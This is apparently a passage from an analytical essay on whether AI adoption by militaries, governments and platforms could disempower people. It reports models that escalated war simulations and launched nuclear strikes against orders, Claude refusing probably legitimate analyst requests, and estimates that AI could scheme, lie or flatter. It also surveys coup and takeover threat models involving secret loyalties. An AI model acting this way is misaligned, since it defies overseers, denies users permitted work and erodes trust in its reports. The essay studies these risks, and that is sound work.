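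In Ukraine, jamming gives the military a strong reason to remove people from the last step of an attack. Drone pilots often lose their radio link shortly before impact, so developers have built drones that can follow a target on their own once the pilot selects it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The pilot still decides what to attack, but cannot call off the strike after losing the link. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer considers the Minab strike an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare.

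Evidence about China mostly concerns purchases. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI-related contracts of the Chinese military. The military was buying systems for uses including intelligence analysis, maintenance, target recognition and autonomous vehicles. The contracts do not show how much authority officers gave these systems. In 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to check compliance.

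| Country | Analysis | Choosing targets | Deciding to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Maven combines intelligence from many sources | Maven recommends targets and weapons | People approve strikes, according to officials |
| Israel | Lavender processes intelligence on individuals | Lavender marks suspects, according to officers; the military disputes this | People approve, in as little as 20 seconds according to one officer |
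| Ukraine | Maven supplied some coordinates in 2022 | Pilots select targets for drones | Pilots decide, but some drones finish the attack alone |
| China | The military has bought AI for analysis | It has bought target-recognition systems | Practice is secret |

### Who sets the limits?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a developer could restrict what a military does with its model. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The January strategy then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180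 days.

Talks broke down in February 2026. Hours before the first strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. But Maven relied on Claude, and the Pentagon kept using it. According to Money.bg, the Pentagon considered itself too dependent on the model to stop in the middle of a war. The order was an unplanned test of whether the Pentagon could do without Claude at short notice, and it could not. The Pentagon has since begun to remove Claude. But it plans to avoid such dependence by making models easier to swap, which does not return any work to people, just as when banks change suppliers.

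On 4 March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, which barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged both designations, and in August Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it and had no real reason to think the company would sabotage its model, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

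The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind that designation is broader and can apply to a company with no hostile intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to prevent uses the department considered necessary and permitted, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

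On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling stands for now. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

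The Pentagon could not force Anthropic to drop its two limits, but it could switch to other suppliers. Google, OpenAI and xAI already supply GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon named all three as possible replacements for Claude in Maven. One developer's refusal may therefore delay a military use of AI without preventing it. If all the leading developers kept the same limits, the Pentagon would have to accept those limits, use weaker models or build its own.

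Claude had also refused some requests, including some about threat assessments and intercepted messages describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Some of these tasks were probably legitimate, so the refusals were a problem for analysts. But the strategy demands models with no limits that could block lawful military uses. A soldier may also have to obey a lawful order, but he can refuse at his own risk if he thinks it is wrong. A military that removes such refusals from its models loses a check that its human staff would have provided. Keeping them would give the developer some control, since it decides what the model refuses.

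### Rules and claims in civil government

Civil servants are using AI to write documents that have legal effect. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft regulations. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. According to ProPublica, the department's top lawyer did not want perfect rules and told staff, "We want good enough." The department's rules cover aircraft safety and gas pipelines, so a mistake could affect people who have never heard of the rule. But agencies normally have to publish proposed regulations for comment, and courts can overturn them, so people outside the department can still object.

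Nevada has used a Google system to help decide appeals over unemployment benefits. The system drafts a ruling from the hearing transcript, and an official reviews the draft. State officials expected the system to cut the time per ruling from several hours to about five minutes in some cases. An official may be able to correct a draft in five minutes, but not read a long transcript and reach an independent view of the case.

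A government can automate debt claims without advanced AI. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a simple formula to estimate people's fortnightly income from annual tax records, then demanded that they repay benefits. Previously, a caseworker had to raise each debt, and staff examined about 20,000 cases a year. The scheme could start that many each week. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Legal challenges ended the scheme, the government refunded the money, and a royal commission exposed what had happened. People regained control, but this took years and came after the harm was done.

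Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress, which legislators use to supervise the executive (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). If officials barely check a spending report and congressional staff ask a chatbot to summarise it, the report could be written and reviewed without anyone understanding how the money was spent.

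### How readily do people follow machine advice?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested deference to AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

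This matters for a military that is introducing AI quickly. The Pentagon went from about 80,000 AI users to 1.5 million in a year, according to Smith (2026), *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*. Many of the new users may know just enough to trust AI too much. But the participants in the experiment were ordinary adults with no lives at stake, and trained officers might be more careful.

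Training does not reliably stop people from following wrong advice from AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training in AI, then asked them to diagnose six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

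The way a model presents its advice can affect how much people rely on it. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues found that participants agreed with a language model less often, and answered more accurately, when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". A military could use the same method, but a system that displays a target as a box on a map may give users no sign of doubt.

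Deferring to AI models would be especially dangerous if they gave reckless advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which language models acted as national leaders or military decision-makers. In one study, all five models tested tended to escalate conflicts. In another study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The simulations used invented countries and older models, so they do not show how a military system would behave, but they give officers a reason to distrust a model's recommendation even when its reasoning sounds careful.

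### Has AI replaced anyone whose refusal would have mattered?

The clearest refusal to work on Maven came from engineers. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on the project, and several resigned. Google let the contract expire, but Palantir took over. The Pentagon found other people willing to do the work, so it didn't need AI to replace anyone.

Targeting is the task in which AI has come closest to replacing people. If each member of a targeting staff independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of publicly objecting to an unlawful list of targets, the chance of at least one objection would be 86 per cent with a staff of 2,000 and 2 per cent with a staff of 20. These staff sizes come from a comparison with Iraq that rests on the military's own claims. The smaller group might still be more careful, but it gives leaders fewer people to persuade, even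 if a person approves every strike.

People still carry out the strikes. The campaign against Iran needed pilots, sailors, technicians and commanders, and a large enough group of them could have stopped it by refusing. None of the cases described here involved AI carrying out an order that soldiers or officials had rejected. Militaries and governments use AI widely for office work and increasingly rely on it for analysis and target selection, and there are credible reports that human approval in Israel was nominal. But this evidence doesn't show that any government can now use force on a large scale without its people's cooperation.

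Outsiders might not learn of such a change when it happened. The Pentagon's AI strategy lists further projects in a classified annex, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran. Neither has published how often officers reject its recommendations. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the institutions that use these systems for assurance that people make the final decision.

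People outside the military also still have some influence. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republicans' defeats in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. The war was still going on more than three weeks later.

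## How much do platform companies' AI systems shape what people see and believe?

Most people know about a war only from what they read and watch, and platform companies let AI select much of that. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) notes that about half of US adults get news from social media at least sometimes, and a quarter call it their main source. Google has ranked websites automatically since 1998, and Facebook has had a news feed since 2006. Nobody approves a feed before it appears on someone's phone. Few institutions have delegated such an important decision to AI for so long, so platforms are the best evidence of what has happened so far when a few institutions adopt AI deeply.

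### How a feed is made

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a user sees and in what order. Twitter, now X, published much of its system's code in 2023. When a user opened the app, the system first narrowed hundreds of millions of recent posts to about 1,500 candidates. Roughly half came from accounts the user followed, and most of the rest were posts that similar users had liked.

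A model then predicted how the user would respond to each candidate. It predicted ten kinds of response, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. These included retweeting the post, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

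Score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The system removed posts from blocked accounts and limited how many posts in a row came from one author, then placed the highest-scoring posts near the top.

The company decides how much weight each kind of reaction gets when its system ranks posts. In April 2023, Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. The system multiplied the predicted chance of each reaction by its weight and added the results to score a post. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, and a 4 per cent chance each of liking and replying to a political insult. On these two reactions alone, the insult scores 0.56 and the photo 0.185, so the insult ranks higher even though the user is more likely to like the photo.

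| Post | Score with Twitter's weights | Score if a reply also had a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.185 | 0.055 |
| Political insult | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The insult scores three times as high as the photo with Twitter's weights, but a lower weight for replies puts the photo first, even though the user and the model's predictions are the same. Twitter also gave a weight of −369 to the chance that a user would report a post. If that chance were 0.2 per cent for the insult, its score would fall by 0.74 and the photo would come first.

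X published a newer version in January 2026. It now makes the predictions with a network like the one behind Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, and uses few hand-written rules. The final score is still a weighted sum, but X did not publish the new weights.

A system that predicts responses well may still show people things they don't want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users, collecting the top ten posts from each user's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users about each post. The ranked posts contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

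When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the posts by what users said they wanted, the resulting feed contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that users already agreed with. Platforms use some surveys and "show less" buttons in their rankings, but they rely mainly on engagement, which is much easier to observe. This reliance is a mild form of the problem Christiano warned about, in which systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people want.

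### How much of what people see does AI select?

Meta reported that an average of 3.54 billion people a day used at least one of its apps in September 2025. In April 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that AI recommended about 30 per cent of the posts in Facebook's feed and more than half of what people saw on Instagram. Those figures cover posts from accounts users don't follow. Software also decides the order of posts from friends, so its influence extends beyond the share Zuckerberg gave. A YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations produced more than 70 per cent of viewing time. Companies choose when to release such numbers, and outsiders can't check them.

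Users often have an alternative to an algorithmic feed but seldom choose it. X lets people switch to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow. Of the active users Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023, 76 per cent were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

Search engines are moving from ranking sources to writing answers. Google said in July 2025 that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had more than 2 billion monthly users. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source within the summary in 1 per cent of visits with one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits without a summary. Google may be more likely to summarise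 answers to simple questions, which could explain part of this difference.

A ranked list usually shows several sources, so a reader can notice when they disagree. An AI summary may leave the disagreement out, and few readers click through to find it. That gives the system more of the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe.

### Who removes posts?

Platforms also use AI to remove or restrict what people post. EU law requires them to send a statement of reasons for each such decision to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. The database lists 3.8 billion statements over a rolling 180-day period and classifies 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated.

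The 43 per cent figure is weak evidence of how platforms treat news and opinion. The database covers 367 platforms, and unsafe or prohibited products are among the most common violations, so many of the decisions concern goods for sale. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that the eight largest social media platforms submitted only 630 million statements in the second half of 2025.

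Those platforms also report automation inconsistently. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none that way but reported handling practically every post on the day it appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked none in the database but described extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports. The true share of automated decisions on social media could therefore be far from 43 per cent.

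Accuracy figures can mislead too. Facebook reports that its automated moderation is almost 100 per cent accurate, but nearly all posts are harmless, so a tool that never removed anything would also be right most of the time. Precision and recall are more useful. Facebook reports that 96 per cent of the posts its tool flags really break the rules (precision) and that the tool catches 52 per cent of rule-breaking posts (recall). Out of 10,000 rule-breaking posts, it would catch 5,200 and miss 4,800, while wrongly flagging about 217 others. YouTube reports a recall of 0.15 per cent for users' content, so low that it may have calculated the figure differently.

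People can still get platforms to reverse content moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in two years. If platforms made decisions at their recent pace throughout that period, they made about 15 billion and reversed roughly one in 300, though many people never appeal.

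### What happens when researchers change a feed?

In the largest experiments, academics worked with Meta to study Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly over three months.

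Other changes at Meta had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, with no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes. In another experiment, removing reshared posts cut the political news people saw by more than half and reduced their knowledge of the news, but did not significantly affect polarization, according to Scimex, a science news service.

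Gauthier and colleagues did find political effects on X. They worked without the company's help, paying users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions. For example, 25 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. But switching the algorithm off changed little for people who were already using it.

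In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found a way to reorder X's feed without the company's cooperation. For ten days, they moved posts expressing hostility towards the other party or towards democracy up some people's feeds and down others'. People who saw less of this material felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 degrees cooler. Co-author Chenyan Jia says in a Northeastern University article that participants basically could not notice the reordering.

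| Experiment | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed at Meta (Guess and colleagues) | More than 20,000 on each platform | No significant change in attitudes |
| Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 23,377 | No measurable change in attitudes |
| Algorithm switched on at X (Gauthier and colleagues) | 1,206 | Political views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Algorithm switched off at X (Gauthier and colleagues) | 3,759 | No significant change in attitudes |
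| Hostile posts moved on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1,256 | About 2 degrees warmer or cooler towards the other party |

### Why do the results differ?

One likely reason is that an algorithm's effects can remain after somebody switches it off. On X, the algorithm led people to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they had switched back to the chronological setting. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that after seven weeks of algorithmic ranking, people's chronological feeds would contain 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts. The Meta experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, so it would have missed this kind of effect. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

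The companies' algorithms also differed, with Meta's ranking showing people less political content than a chronological feed would have and X's showing them more. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a critique of claims that Meta's ranking divides people, points out that Facebook's ranking even reduced political content from like-minded sources. X's algorithm made posts from news organisations 58 per cent less common and favoured posts from political activists.

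The studies measured different outcomes too. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in opinions about policies and current events, mostly among Republicans and independents. They found no effect on party loyalty or hostility towards the other party, which are probably harder to change. Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility towards the other party, but by deliberately moving hostile posts.

### What can't these experiments show about a whole society?

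An experiment lasting a few months can miss an effect that builds up slowly. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimate that Americans' hostility towards the other party grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. That averages about 0.007 standard deviations every three months. The Meta studies could reliably detect only effects of about 0.03 or more. Even if feeds had caused all of the growth, the studies would have missed their effect at this average pace.

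Experiments that change one person's feed also leave everyone else's unchanged. A participant with a chronological feed still talks to friends who use the algorithm and reads journalists who write for it. Politicians adapt to the algorithm as well. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that started conversations. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal Facebook documents, that a Polish party's social media team said it had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent because of the change. These experiments cannot detect such an effect, because both groups are exposed to the same politicians.

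Feeds are unlikely to be the main cause of American polarization, which was rising long before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and several other rich countries saw no similar rise. Feeds could still influence which issues people consider important.

### Can AI argue better than people?

A recommender system selects what other people have written, while a chatbot can write its own arguments and answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people skilled at persuasion. Researchers mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, first released the study in June 2026. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

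In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. AI moved their ratings by about 13 points, compared with about 5 for ordinary people and 8 for elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. Even after two four-hour sessions studying how the AI argued, they remained less persuasive than the AI.

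The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner gave them inaccurate information.

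In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a professional fundraiser.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

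The study measures how well chatbots persuade people who are already listening, but most people would not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot unless they were paid. If 1 per cent of voters did, and each moved by 13 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.13 points. If a feed used by half of all voters moved each of its users by just 1 point, the average shift would be 0.5 points, almost four times as large. A company that controls distribution can therefore have more influence than one with a more persuasive model.

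Google, Meta and X have put AI assistants into products that people already use every day. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides in a political contest use the same few models, the suppliers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so out of place, but it would be much harder to notice if a chatbot left out one argument on one subject.

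### Who holds the influence?

The company has the most deliberate influence, because it sets the ranking system's objective and can change it for everyone at once. The newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 in February 2023, after he complained that too few people were seeing them. Within a day, users found their feeds full of his posts.

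But companies don't choose every effect of their systems. In 2021, before Musk bought the company, Twitter's own researchers reported that its algorithm amplified politicians on the right more than those on the left in six of the seven countries they studied, but they could not say why. Nobody at Twitter seems to have intended this, so the finding is weak evidence that the company's owners were using the algorithm for political ends, and better evidence that people can set an objective without knowing its political effects.

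Users influence their feeds through what they click, watch and follow. A user who hides every post about football will probably see less football. But Milli and colleagues found that the system learns more from impulsive reactions than from what people would choose on reflection. Users also have little say in how the platform weights these signals. If they leave, they lose contact with everyone who stays.

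No one has found political aims in the recommender system, but it makes too many choices for people to take over one by one. If 3.5 billion people each saw 100 posts a day, and an editor took one second to choose each post, the work would need about 12 million editors on eight-hour shifts. People could still replace the ranking with a simple rule, such as showing the newest posts first. The obstacle is mainly commercial, since Guess and colleagues found that users spend much less time on a chronological feed.

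### Do platforms refute the narrow hypothesis?

If deep automation in a few powerful institutions were enough for disempowerment, platforms should have produced some sign of it by now. They reach billions of people, are hard to replace and have automated their most important decision, what to show each user, for about twenty years. Yet voters still remove governments, which still constrain platforms. A US law led TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of its American business in January 2026. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. The country voted again the following May. The measured effects of feeds on political attitudes are also small.

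Supporters of the narrow hypothesis can reply that platforms have not met its conditions. People still set the objectives, so control has not passed to AI. Ranking is also only one of the functions the hypothesis covers. Voters who dislike what platforms do can act through the courts, ministries and security services as long as people staff those institutions. Until recently, recommender systems mostly selected from what people had made, but AI can now also write the material and discuss it with each reader.

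Defenders of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis could also argue that elections are weak evidence against it, because voting can continue normally while AI narrows what voters know about. This is possible, but the argument is too convenient if no evidence from platforms could ever count against the hypothesis. A more useful question would be whether people outside a platform can change what its algorithm is optimized for.

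Regulators have so far had limited success in changing how platforms rank content. They have won users a right to appeal, and the EU requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, but the companies still decide what the default feed is designed to do. The €120 million fine the EU imposed on X in December 2025 was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers, not for how X ranks posts.

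Platforms therefore count against the simplest version of the narrow hypothesis, in which automating one kind of powerful institution is enough to disempower people. People could still lose influence if armies, courts and ministries also hand over their decisions to AI. So far, most of the influence that users and editors have lost has gone to the people who own and run a few companies.

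## Would deep adoption by a few institutions disempower humanity, or only most people?

If armies and ministries automated their decisions as deeply as platforms have, a few people might still choose what the AI systems aim for. In that case, most people would have lost their influence, but humanity as a whole would not have, because a small group of humans would still be in control. This is power concentration. *Position* warns of a larger loss, the "permanent disempowerment of humanity".

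Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that a state has less reason to look after citizens whose work it no longer needs. But he doesn't see how the people at the top would lose control too, unless their AI was misaligned, meaning it pursued aims they had not given it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he estimates that dozens of people control them. Truthful AI would warn these people that they were about to lose power, and a group that small could probably agree on how to prevent it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power to aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes "very rough" and doesn't derive the figure from anything.

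Davidson makes a similar argument about money. When people stop earning wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition might force an owner to let AI run her business unsupervised, but she could still keep the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could make so many copies of them that wages fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson acknowledges that only a small fraction of people would own most of this capital, so the argument applies to those owners and not to the public.

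One of the first critics to comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues also expected power concentration, as long as three conditions held:

1. AI systems do not lie or tamper with measurements in serious ways if their makers want to prevent it.
2. No powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
3. No global war becomes so desperate that leaders are willing to risk destroying humanity.

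Under these conditions, owners would know what their AI systems were doing, and a politician could win votes by pointing out that people were starving while the economy served AI. The critic was unsure about the first condition, and gave a 20 per cent chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against its makers. If it didn't scheme, the critic still saw a 10 per cent chance that it would lie in serious ways despite some effort to prevent it. Together, these estimates imply about a 28 per cent chance that the first condition fails.

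One of the paper's authors replied that people could lose control even if the conditions mostly held. He expected the second condition to weaken first, because companies could let AI systems make the decisions that owners normally make even if the law denied those systems property. He also argued that much of the harm companies do comes from pursuing profit ruthlessly, which does not require outright lies.

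### Can leaders who must compete choose freely?

Suppose a shipping company uses an AI system that sets prices and signs contracts within seconds. The chief executive can order it to wait for her staff to review each contract, and it will obey. But if the review takes a day, many customers will sign with a rival first, and she could lose the market.

How much power she keeps depends on whether human control shrinks her business once or slows its growth every year. Suppose her company and its only rival start at the same size. If reviews shrink her business by a tenth once, and both companies then grow at the same rate, she keeps 47 per cent of the market. If reviews hold her growth to 20 per cent a year while her rival grows by 30 per cent, her share falls to 31 per cent after ten years and 8 per cent after thirty.

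Some critics of the paper expect that owners would spend some extra time once to make their AI trustworthy, then let it compete at full speed on their behalf. One of the paper's authors expects the extra work to recur, because thorough checks will remain expensive and companies willing to skip them will win. Neither side has evidence from companies run by AI.

The chief executive could also ask the government to make every shipping company review its contracts. This would be difficult with hundreds of rivals in dozens of countries, but three frontier developers in one country could agree on such a rule much more easily. Davidson's attempt to make the best case for disempowerment therefore assumes about 20 frontier developers, several rival groups of countries and hundreds of companies adapting the models. He doesn't assume a small elite because he finds it hard to explain how its members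 would lose control.

Deep adoption by a few institutions could take power from most people, but the fewer institutions there are, the easier it is for their leaders to stay in control, which is a serious problem for the narrow hypothesis.

Even a few leaders might fail to agree. Davidson describes two countries that each want to verify the other's AI. This would require each to let the other's AI inspect its training data and code, which could reveal its secrets. A leader might also knowingly choose a bad bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a century before his AI systems take over, which would leave his successors with no choice.

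### What if leaders see only what AI shows them?

Leaders can defend their power only if they can tell that they are losing it. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional case in which a US president wants to block a merger that would create a company with 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models from a national AI council predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake the United States, and the plan to block it fails. The council's AI systems all run on technology from Apex, one of the merging companies, and subtly favour it.

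The president has unknowingly lost influence to Apex's executives. Relying on AI for information can therefore move power from one group of people to another. Everyone would lose power only if the information also misled the people who supply it.

Davidson describes one way this could happen. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell it to them. The companies don't want to admit, even internally, that their products mislead people, and eventually their own executives rely on the same models. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts it would go that far, because AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it, and a developer's staff would have strong reasons to keep a truthful model for themselves.

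One of the paper's authors describes a more ordinary scenario, in which a government deploys a powerful AI system and officials disagree about its instructions. Some want it to promote world peace, and others want it to put their own country first. The factions keep editing the instructions until the system mostly promotes the growth of one part of the government, an outcome few of them wanted. This requires no deception, and committees already write muddled compromises.

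Kulveit, replying to Davidson, argues that an institution's AI will serve the institution and not the person nominally in charge. If the US government's AI systems obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. If the systems served the state in general, no particular person would direct them. Davidson asks why officials would not notice this and change the systems' aims, and why AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people.

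Kulveit leaves out a third option, in which the systems follow laws and instructions that legislators, ministers and judges can change through fixed procedures. A civil service is supposed to work roughly this way. People would then keep control without any one person having it, as long as they understood what the systems were doing well enough to use the procedures.

### Does ownership secure control?

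The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the King's name. Its 13th-century forerunners served kings who had a large say in what to collect and could spend the revenue. Today's king has almost no say in either. Kulveit suggests that AI could similarly earn money in the name of owners who have little control over how the money is earned or spent.

A reader of the exchange objected that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. If company owners fought as hard, the process would look more like a violent AI takeover than gradual disempowerment. The comparison is also weak because the kings' power passed to other people. It shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but not that humanity as a whole can lose power.

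Owners also need a state that enforces their rights. Kulveit argues that this dependence would matter more if people no longer earned wages. Davidson replies that property already depends entirely on the state. One could answer on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses her savings can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good reason for most people to worry, but it applies less to an owner with influence over the police and courts.

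Many people can't buy the most valuable assets. According to the same reply, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. But these legal limits would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they would tend to concentrate wealth among the humans who can invest.

An owner may also lose the ability to check what happens at her company. Suppose a woman inherits a mining company run by AI and tells the AI to close a profitable mine that is poisoning a river. If the mine closes and the river recovers, she controls the company, even though she couldn't run a mine herself. Shareholders today often know little about how their companies work, and they still get most of the benefits. But if she learns about the mine only from the company's AI, she can't tell whether the AI closed it or only said it did.

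She could ask another developer's model to check, though Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors suggests that it might make the same mistakes. Sending someone to test the water would be better, as long as people still knew how. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) discusses Subramanyam Sahoo's proposal that delegation weakens people's abilities until they can no longer resist further delegation. The post accepts that this loss is part of the cause but disagrees with Sahoo about when the decline starts. If delegation does have this effect, the founder of an AI-run company might be able to keep control of it, but her grandchildren might not.

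Culture could also change what owners want. Kulveit says that anonymous accounts on X influence Elon Musk's thinking, although he is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, and that people who follow ideas that harm them tend to lose influence. Being persuaded is also different from losing control, because an owner who changes her mind can still act on her new opinion. The distinction is less clear if AI supplies nearly everything she reads and no person chose what it promotes.

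Mowshowitz expects competition to push owners into giving up control even if developers succeed in aligning each system with its user and developer. The disagreement with Davidson is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without terrible results. Such a system might increase its owner's profits as she asked without ever telling her that she was becoming irrelevant.

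### How could a few people take power?

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most direct route and identifies three ways AI could let someone seize power without needing many people to help or stand aside. A leader could deploy AI that is loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that later run the government or the army. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better at planning, hacking or designing weapons than anything its opponents have.

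80,000 Hours adds economic forces and interference with what people know, which it argues would make power grabs easier. It estimates that running Amazon takes 1.5 million people, so even its founder has had to persuade many others to work for him. If AI did the work, he would not need their consent. These routes differ in how widely AI has to spread.

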